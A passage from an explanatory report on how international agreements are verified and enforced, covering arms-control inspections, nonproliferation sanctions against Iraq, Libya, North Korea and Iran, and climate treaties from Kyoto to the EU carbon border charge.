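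New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The United States wants a broader treaty that covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China still refuses to take part.

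Only looser contacts have followed. Washington and Moscow agreed to restore a military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. At Shenzhen in November, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for China, Russia and the United States to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that officials from the three countries will stay in contact. None of the three now has a treaty right to send inspectors to count another's warheads.

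### When an inspector learns too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons because the inspections that would prove compliance can also expose military weaknesses. Inspectors may learn where to aim an attack, which defences are weak and how little ammunition is in store. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. In its model, if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

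Monitoring must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter it, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how these two conditions can conflict.

Suppose that a secret attempt to build a weapon costs 1.5 and has a 0.5 chance of succeeding. Success would leave the state 12 better off than punishment would. Its expected gain from trying is 0.5 × 12 − 1.5 = 4.5. Keeping the agreement brings a reward worth 6. The state loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it, with probability *t*. Cheating does not pay if:

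6 × (0.5 + 0.5*t*) > 4.5, so *t* > 0.5.

Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to the inspecting state. The table shows what that state could gain by attacking each of two countries, depending on how closely it monitors them. The sites that need inspection hold few other secrets in one country and many in the other.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Value of attacking, few other secrets | Value of attacking, many other secrets |
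|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | 0.3 | 7 | 7 |
| Inspections of selected sites | 0.7 | 9 | 12 |
| Inspections anywhere, at any time | 0.95 | 11 | 15 |

Inspecting selected sites works in the first country because it catches enough cheating and leaves the agreement worth more than an attack. No level of monitoring works in the second, because satellites and spies miss too much and any inspection good enough to deter cheating makes an attack worthwhile.

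Iraq resembled the second country. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office responsible for concealing it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq blocked inspectors most often at these sites. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

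Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if it had not faced this danger. The evidence that Saddam feared for his safety is strong, because it includes recordings of his meetings. Their claim about the war is less certain, because the American government had been trying to remove him for years and a clean report from inspectors might not have satisfied it.

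The great powers could limit battleships without inspectors in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s because each ship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies and journalists could see it. Aircraft were harder to limit, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections before it would accept limits on air and land forces, but Britain refused. The British government feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise of help against Germany.

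During the INF negotiations the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet officers in its most sensitive factories. Negotiators settled for continuous monitoring at one plant on each side. They also found a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' secrecy was hiding waste and incompetence more than military strength.

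The theory also fits Putin's complaint about bomber bases, but it does not fully explain the end of New START. The inspection rules had worked for nine years, but the relationship between the two governments changed. Three sets of cases also cannot show how often the trade-off prevents agreements. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for nearly 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this does not show how much of that spending better inspection rules would have prevented.

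If they are right, openness is in one respect less dangerous for strong states than for weak ones. Nothing an inspector found in Utah would have made it safe to attack the United States, whereas knowing where Saddam slept might have helped an enemy kill him. Yet the NPT subjects weak states to more inspection than strong ones. Strong states do have more advanced technology to protect. This was the American concern about inspections of drug companies and missile factories, and it would apply equally to inspections of AI laboratories.

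Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. The IAEA comes close to this, but the infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust such an inspector. Better satellites and sensors would also help by allowing checks without visits. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, by which time satellites could count the launchers.

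### Checking emissions from outside

Outsiders can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions without sending anyone there. Most of these emissions come from coal, oil and gas, so researchers multiply the amount of each fuel burned by its carbon content. EDGAR and similar databases do this for every country, using energy statistics. Satellites provide a partial check because they measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and can trace large methane leaks to individual oil and gas sites, but they are much worse at measuring a whole country's emissions.

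These methods are useful even when a strong state's own figures are wrong or missing. In 2015 China revised its statistics to show it had burned up to 17% more coal in some earlier years than it had reported. The United States missed the April 2025 deadline for sending its annual emissions inventory to the UN, but outside estimates still showed its emissions rising that year. Inspection is also less threatening for emissions, because a rival gains no military advantage from knowing how much coal a power station burns.

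However, detection rarely leads to a penalty. Under the Paris Agreement, most countries must report their emissions every two years, but the experts who review the reports can only suggest improvements. The UN Environment Programme uses satellites to warn governments and companies about large methane leaks. By late 2024 it had sent about 1,200 warnings, and only about 1% had received a substantive response.

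Exposure alone did work against China in one case under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that the banned chemical CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. The following year, measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers without facing sanctions from other countries, and emissions soon fell sharply. But China was already enforcing a ban on CFC-11, and the factories mostly served makers of insulating foam, who could use other chemicals. Closing the factories cost China far less than giving up coal would.

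## Whether sanctions and force stop weapons programmes

Detection alone seldom stops a government that has decided to build nuclear weapons. To stop it, other states have to offer it incentives, impose sanctions or destroy what it has built. Sanctions seem to have a poor record. Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb despite them, and Iran enriched more uranium as sanctions grew heavier. But very few governments have started a nuclear weapons programme since 1980, and fear of sanctions may be one reason.

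### The threat of sanctions

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the American political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions work mainly as a threat. Leaders with a lot to lose consider the risk of sanctions and decide against starting a weapons programme, so the United States never has to punish them and nobody counts these cases as successes.

For this to happen, the threat has to be believable, and Miller thinks it became so only in the late 1970s. Until then, American presidents decided case by case whether to act. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress wrote penalties into law. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off most economic and military aid to countries that traded in uranium-enrichment equipment without accepting safeguards on all their nuclear plants. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 did the same for equipment to extract plutonium, and also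 covered countries that tested a bomb. The United States could still make exceptions, as it did for Pakistan in the 1980s, but now had to do so openly.

Miller tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He also compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that after the change in policy, countries that depended on the United States for trade and security were less likely to start a weapons programme. Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, says that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since.

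The sanctions that the United States imposed after the late 1970s failed to stop programmes already under way. Miller explains this as a selection effect, meaning that the observed cases are not typical. Suppose 20 governments are considering a bomb. Twelve depend heavily on the United States, and a credible threat of sanctions deters them all. The other eight go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in eight, or 12.5%, but American policy prevented or ended 13 of the 20 possible programmes, or 65%.

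South Korea and Taiwan fit the argument because both started their programmes before Congress passed these laws and depended heavily on American support. Later targets had much less to lose, because Libya and Iran had broken with the United States and North Korea had hardly ever traded with it.

### How firm the statistics are

Other changes in the late 1970s could also have discouraged weapons programmes. More countries joined the NPT, and exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on stricter rules. Miller's comparison partly accounts for such changes, because one that affected all countries equally would not have discouraged mainly those that depended on the United States. The effect of the exporters' rules is harder to separate from that of American sanctions, because the rules most affected countries that bought their technology from the United States and its allies. American military protection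 is a less convincing alternative explanation, because most of the alliances were older than the sanctions laws.

Mark Bell, another political scientist, criticised the whole field, not Miller's study in particular, in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016). He re-examined the variables that statistical studies had used to explain why countries seek the bomb. Few held up when he changed which other variables were in the model, and the variables did little to help predict cases that had not been used to build it. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly reports that studies of the treaty's effect have reached different results.

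The basic difficulty is that weapons programmes are so rare. Suppose 40 countries depend on the United States, and each has a 0.5% chance of starting a programme in any year. The expected number of new programmes over 24 years is:

40 × 24 × 0.005 = 4.8.

A threat that halved the risk would reduce the expected number of new programmes from 4.8 to 2.4. But if each country decides independently, two or fewer would start about 14% of the time even if the threat had no effect. Reclassifying one or two doubtful cases could therefore change a study's conclusion. The histories of South Korea and Taiwan are stronger evidence, because both governments changed course after explicit American threats.

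*The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from CNAS, another American think tank, points out that a threat of sanctions works only if a government believes it can avoid them by not seeking a bomb. If it expects the same penalty either way, the penalty has no effect on its decision. The United States has often found it harder to promise to withhold sanctions than to threaten them.

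### Iraq, Libya and North Korea

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. All five permanent members voted for the resolution, which kept an almost total trade embargo in place to make Iraq comply. Inspectors destroyed the nuclear plants that had survived the bombing, while the embargo deprived Iraq of the money and parts it needed to rebuild them. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

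Military defeat, inspections and sanctions together had therefore disarmed Iraq, though the embargo left ordinary Iraqis in terrible poverty. But the United States gave Saddam Hussein little reason to prove that he had disarmed. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made it official policy to seek Saddam's removal. He kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States went to war over weapons he no longer had.

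Libya received a clearer offer. Muammar Qaddafi's government had wanted a nuclear bomb since the 1970s, and from the late 1990s it bought centrifuges and a weapon design from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. The UN had imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, not over nuclear weapons. Separate American sanctions kept out oil companies that Libya needed. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached Britain about giving up their weapons programmes. That October, Western authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and in December Qaddafi announced that he would disarm.

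The Bush administration gave the invasion of Iraq much of the credit for Libya's decision to abandon its weapons programmes. But according to Martin Indyk, an American official involved in secret talks with Libya in 1999, the Libyans had offered to do so during those talks. The invasion may have hurried a decision that years of economic isolation had made attractive. Libya also had relatively little to give up, because it was far from having a working bomb. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

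In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him. The Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians during the uprising, so the war had nothing to do with his former nuclear programme. North Korea's foreign ministry nevertheless described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

North Korea was much harder to coerce. American officials considered bombing its main nuclear site in 1994, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, the South Korean capital. Instead, North Korea agreed with the United States to stop producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the agreement collapsed.

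After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council adopted increasingly severe sanctions. The last major resolution, in December 2017, limited imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year and required other countries to send North Korean workers home. By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests and launched missiles that could probably reach the United States. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, had voted for the sanctions but did not want its neighbour to collapse.

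The great powers then stopped agreeing even on new sanctions. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed further penalties for North Korea's missile launches. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts, which had investigated breaches of the sanctions since 2009. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Russia was by then using North Korean missiles and shells in Ukraine, so the panel had begun to investigate Russia's breaches. The sanctions remain in force, because repealing them would take a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. But the panel needed a new mandate every year, so a single veto could close it. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate.

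North Korea kept building weapons under much heavier nuclear sanctions than Libya ever faced, so the severity of the sanctions does not explain why these cases ended differently. Libya could expect better relations and foreign investment if it disarmed, whereas North Korea could refuse and still expect China to keep its economy going. Later, North Korea could also sell weapons to Russia. Russia became more lenient towards North Korea when it needed its help in a war, as the United States had with Pakistan in the 1980s.

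### Iran under the 2015 deal

The Security Council's sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 mainly restricted nuclear, missile and arms trade. The United States and the European Union added much heavier economic penalties. From 2012 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled certain oil payments through Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by about half.

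Iran first responded by expanding its programme. It had fewer than 200 centrifuges running in 2003 and had installed about 19,000 ten years later. But in June 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end the country's isolation. The United States also accepted that a final agreement could allow some enrichment. Sanctions gave Iran a reason to negotiate, but the American concession on enrichment made a deal easier to accept.

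Iran reached the agreement in July 2015 with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. It could keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, at no more than 3.67% uranium-235. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, so the uranium-235 in it comes to:

203 × 0.0367 = about 7.4 kg.

This is less than a third of the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Iran also cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000, stopped enriching at its underground plant at Fordow, and removed the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

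Opponents objected that the limits were temporary and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Some restrictions on centrifuges would begin to ease after eight to ten years, though the 300 kg limit was to last until 2031. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear commitments.

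No other party to the deal could penalise the United States for leaving. The European governments opposed the withdrawal and created a payment company so that their firms could trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed only one transaction before they closed it, because large companies would not risk losing access to the American market. The United States was therefore in practice exempt from the deal, and its sanctions prevented the other parties from giving Iran much of what they had promised. A reviewer of Miller's later book, writing for ISSF, an online forum on international security, thought the withdrawal showed how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by the other political party. This makes it harder for any American president to promise convincingly that a country which complies will be free of sanctions.

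Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it started enriching to 60%. The IAEA estimates that it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to that level when Israel attacked in June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained:

440.9 × 0.60 = about 265 kg of uranium-235.

That is more than 35 times the amount in the entire stock that the deal allowed. Iran exceeded the limit on its stock only after the United States had withdrawn. Supporters of the withdrawal can argue that Iran would have expanded its programme anyway as the limits expired, but this limit still had more than a decade to run when Iran exceeded it.

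### The strikes and the loss of inspections

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months in a leaked early assessment, while American officials later said it was about two years.

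Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In early September 2025 the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Britain, France and Germany had already started the procedure to restore UN sanctions, which returned at the end of the month. In November Iran declared the inspection agreement void. Its currency lost value after the sanctions returned, but its government still did not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

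On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting more nuclear facilities. Their reasons went beyond the nuclear programme and included changing Iran's government. After an April ceasefire, the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that it would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and would have waived some sanctions without ending them permanently. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected his inspectors to return, but Iran said it would admit them only after a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

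The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, after putting off the decision three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). When Grossi issued his next report, on 13 November, the agency still did not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency also could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports.

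Before the 2025 attacks, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. In the three months before the November report, they visited only twice, both times at the Bushehr power station, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Concerned About Enrichment Plant at Unknown Location in Isfahan* (2026). The table compares the limits in the 2015 deal with the situation before and after the attacks.

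| | Under the 2015 deal | June 2025, before the strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | Up to 60% | Unknown |
| Uranium-235 in the enriched stock | At most about 7.4 kg | About 265 kg in the most enriched part alone | Unknown |
| Inspections | Daily access to Natanz; Additional Protocol in use | Almost daily visits; Additional Protocol suspended | Bushehr only |

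Iran told the IAEA's board in September that giving inspectors safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that there was no technical obstacle and that inspectors were ready to return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency must first condemn the attacks. Iranian officials also say information from inspections could help their enemies plan new attacks (Okaz, *Iran Defies the Atomic Agency*, 2026).

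Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in Iraq. The fear is plausible in a country bombed twice in a year. Iran could also use it as an excuse if it had moved its uranium and wanted to hide it. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true without inspections.

By early December, Trump had said the United States was no longer looking for an agreement, and Iran was refusing to discuss its nuclear programme until the war and the blockade ended, according to India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*. Okaz reports that Iranian food prices had more than doubled in a year. The pressure may be meant to bring back inspectors, but Iran has no clear assurance that admitting them would end it, a weakness that CNAS identified in 2019.

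### Did the attacks delay a bomb or make one more attractive?

Israel destroyed a nearly finished Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. Supporters of the strikes on Iran can cite this case, but Syria's programme depended on one plant, built with North Korean help, and the country was in a civil war within four years. Iran's programme is much larger, and thousands of Iranians know how to run it.

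Iraq is a closer parallel. Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, before the reactor had started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid turned a hesitant exploration of nuclear weapons into a determined secret programme. The raid removed one route to a bomb, but Iraq then put far more effort into uranium enrichment, which inspectors failed to find until after the 1991 war.

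The strikes on Iran did more damage than the Osirak raid. They probably set back its ability to enrich large amounts of uranium, and rebuilding the known plants would be slow and hard to hide. But enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach the 90% normally used in weapons. If Iran can recover enough of its existing 60% stock, a small hidden plant could finish the enrichment. According to the Reuters report on the September referral, the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of this material remains at one site but has not been able to check.

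Defenders of the strikes also argue that inspections were already failing. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach the day before the first attack, and Iran had waited until that day to declare the Isfahan plant. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors but keeps them out. Still, inspectors were measuring the declared uranium until the bombing started. Nobody outside Iran can measure it now, so the attackers are unsure how much there is or where it is.

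The attacks could encourage other governments to seek nuclear weapons or discourage them. Iraq, Libya and Iran all came under attack without having nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which has them, did not. A government that expects an American or Israeli attack might therefore want a bomb more. But a country may be bombed before it has a weapon to deter an attack, as Iraq, Syria and Iran were.

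The deterrence example from the discussion of selective enforcement can include both effects. In that example, a bomb was worth 10 to a state, the enforcer had a 0.6 chance of stopping the state from getting it, and a penalty above 6.7 was enough to deter the state. The table uses invented numbers to show what might change after an attack on another country.

| Effect of the attack | Value of a bomb | Chance of being stopped | Penalty needed to deter |
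|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| A bomb seems more useful | 16 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| A bomb seems more useful, and enforcers seem readier to use force | 16 | 0.8 | 4 |
| A bomb seems more useful, and governments keep inspectors out | 16 | 0.4 | 24 |

If other governments mainly conclude that enforcers will bomb a programme before it succeeds, the attacks could strengthen deterrence even though they make a bomb more attractive. If governments respond by hiding their plants and excluding inspectors, deterrence becomes much weaker, because enforcers cannot reliably stop a programme they cannot find. Other governments may take years to decide what to conclude, and one that chose to build a bomb would try to hide it.

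Repeated bombing is also expensive for the enforcer. The US Department of Defense estimated that the war had cost $48.3 billion in military spending by November 2026, excluding its effect on fuel prices. Sanctions and negotiation were slow, and the 2015 deal would have only postponed part of the dispute. But while the deal was working, inspectors could confirm the amount and location of Iran's declared uranium. Any new limit would first require finding that uranium again.

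## What happens when strong states must bind themselves

The United States has made large sacrifices to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, which the United States itself has. A climate agreement requires the strongest states to accept the costs of changing their own economies, and other governments have few ways to force them to do so. Governments first tried binding caps on emissions and then targets that each country chooses for itself. More recently, some have tried to charge for the emissions from producing imported goods and burning ships' fuel.

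### Kyoto's caps and the two largest emitters

The Kyoto Protocol's emissions caps for 2008 to 2012 differed from country to country. The European Union accepted a cut of 8% from 1990 levels, the United States 7%, and Japan and Canada 6%. Australia could emit 8% more. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, even though the collapse of Soviet industry had already reduced its emissions by more than a third.

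In July 1997, before negotiators met in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The senators opposed any agreement that capped industrialised countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period, and any that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but the United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

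In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India. Developing countries had a strong case for the exemption at the time, because the average American was responsible for roughly seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese, and rich countries had produced most of the emissions already in the atmosphere. But China's economy then grew so fast that China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. When Kyoto's first period began in 2008, neither of the two largest emitters had a cap.

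The American refusal also weakened the protocol for those that stayed. The protocol could come into force only once industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990 had ratified it. The United States accounted for 36%, so without it almost all the others had to ratify. Japan, Canada and Russia used this leverage in 2001 to win generous credits for carbon absorbed by their forests. Russia ratified only in November 2004, months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the WTO.

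### Canada leaves before the penalty

Canada was the clearest candidate for Kyoto's penalty of 1.3 tonnes in the next period for each tonne of excess. Its cap averaged about 558 million tonnes a year, and it was emitting about 700 million. If it bought no allowances from other countries, its shortfall over five years would be:

5 × (700 − 558) = 710 million tonnes.

With the penalty, it would have owed 710 × 1.3 = 923 million tonnes, or more than a year and a half of its allowed emissions.

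In December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would leave the Kyoto Protocol. He said complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended and long before anyone could have applied the penalty for missing its target. No other country punished Canada for leaving, although Canada was much less powerful than the United States.

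Canada could have avoided the penalty without leaving the protocol by refusing a cap for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, as Japan and Russia did. The penalty was a deduction from a future cap, which has no effect on a country without one. The amendment containing the second set of caps came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

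All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied with it, according to *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Only nine of them emitted more than their caps and had to cover the difference with allowances or credits from elsewhere. Together the 36 beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but about 2.2 billion of this came from the spare allowances of Russia and other former communist countries, whose industries had shrunk before the protocol existed. High compliance may therefore show only that the targets were easy, which is the problem Downs and colleagues identified.

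A better test is to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without caps. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, based this estimate on countries without caps whose emissions had earlier followed a similar path, and found a reduction of about 7%. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, applied a related method to the largest emitters with caps and found very little evidence of any reduction.

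Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, also estimated that the caps reduced emissions inside the participating countries by about 7%. But they found no reduction in the emissions from making the goods those countries consumed, at home or abroad, because the countries imported more carbon-intensive goods. The best estimates of the domestic effect range from almost nothing to 7%, and the effect on the atmosphere was probably smaller. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

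### Why the Paris committee may not punish

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement had seen that governments could refuse or abandon caps, and they needed the United States and China to join. President Obama could not expect the Senate to approve binding targets, so his administration wanted an agreement he could join on his own authority. On the last day in Paris, American officials noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, which would have made setting them a legal duty. The conference's officials changed the word to "should" and presented the change as one of several minor corrections. China and India did not want outsiders judging their targets.

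Article 15 of the Paris Agreement created a committee of 12 experts to help countries comply. The committee can open a case on its own initiative if a government fails to submit a plan or a required report, but not if the plan is weak or the country misses its target. Its strongest response is to state formally that the country has not done what it should.

A better argument for this leniency is that governments choose their own targets, so a penalty for missing them would encourage governments to set cautious ones. A government that thought it could cut emissions by 20% to 30% would promise 20%. Without a penalty, it might promise 30% and try to reach it, although it could just as easily promise 40% and do nothing.

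Many governments do not even meet the deadlines. Only 13 of the 195 parties submitted their new plans on time in February 2025. Still, the outlook has improved since 2015, when the UN Environment Programme projected 3°C to 3.5°C of warming this century under existing policies. The Programme now projects 2.8°C (Vasilopoulos, *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*). Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper over the same years. Subsidies helped lower those prices, and some of the governments that paid them were acting on their Paris plans.

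### Leaving Paris twice

President Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. No country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, so the United States waited until 4 November 2019 to do so and left a year later. President Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The other large emitters stayed in the agreement and did not penalise the United States either time.

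The American withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention does not take effect until February 2027. In early December 2026 the United States was therefore still a party and was required to report its emissions, though it had sent no delegation to that year's climate summit or the one before.

This withdrawal may be harder to reverse than the withdrawals from the Paris Agreement. Only members of the convention can join that agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether that approval would still count. If it does not, rejoining would need the approval of two thirds of the senators voting.

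### The World Court's climate opinion

In 2023 the UN General Assembly, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of governments on climate change. The Court's 15 judges gave a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. They found that each country's plan under the Paris Agreement must reflect its highest possible ambition and, together with the other plans, be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C, so a government may not put whatever it likes in its plan.

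The judges also found that customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, gives every state a duty to prevent serious harm to the climate. Leaving a treaty does not end this duty, so it still applies to the United States. A government could breach it by failing to control emissions, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. The government might then have to stop, promise not to do it again and compensate those harmed.

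The opinion is advisory, so it cannot compel any of this. A country seeking compensation would have to bring a separate case and show a sufficiently direct link between another state's conduct and a particular loss. It would also need that state's consent to the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China and Russia have not given theirs. Germany, Japan and Australia have given general consent with some exceptions, so they are easier to sue than China and the United States, the two largest emitters.

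Even a state that wins its case might not get the other side to comply. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. The climate opinion will probably matter more in national courts, because judges there can cite it against their own governments, which usually obey those courts' orders.

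### The European Union's border charge

The European Union charges heavy industry for emissions by making companies hold an allowance for each tonne. If this only moved production abroad, the Union would repeat the problem that Aichele and Felbermayr found under Kyoto, so it introduced a carbon border adjustment mechanism. This is a charge on imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers began reporting emissions in October 2023. The charge has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, and importers will buy the first certificates in 2027 to cover their 2026 imports.

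Suppose a European company buys 1,000 tonnes of Indian steel. The calculation below uses simplified figures.

First, the importer finds out how much carbon dioxide the steelmaker released. If the steelmaker has no verified figures, the importer must use default values, which are deliberately high. Suppose the figure is 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel.

Next comes a deduction, because European steelmakers still receive many of their allowances free. They get them according to a benchmark for efficient production, here 1.4 tonnes. In 2026 the free share is 97.5% of the benchmark, and the importer deducts the same amount:

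2.0 − 0.975 × 1.4 = 0.635 tonnes.

The importer then pays the European carbon price on the remaining emissions. At €75 a tonne of CO₂, this comes to 0.635 × €75, or about €48, for each tonne of steel and nearly €48,000 for the shipment. If the steelmaker has already paid a carbon price of €10 a tonne in India, the importer pays only the €65 difference, or about €41 for each tonne of steel.

The free allowances are due to end by 2034, so the charge will rise even if the carbon price does not. The table keeps the other figures constant.

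| Year | Free share of the benchmark | Emissions charged per tonne of steel | Charge with no Indian carbon price | Charge with an Indian carbon price of €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 0.635 tonnes | €48 | €41 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 1.279 tonnes | €96 | €83 |
| 2034 | None | 2.0 tonnes | €150 | €130 |

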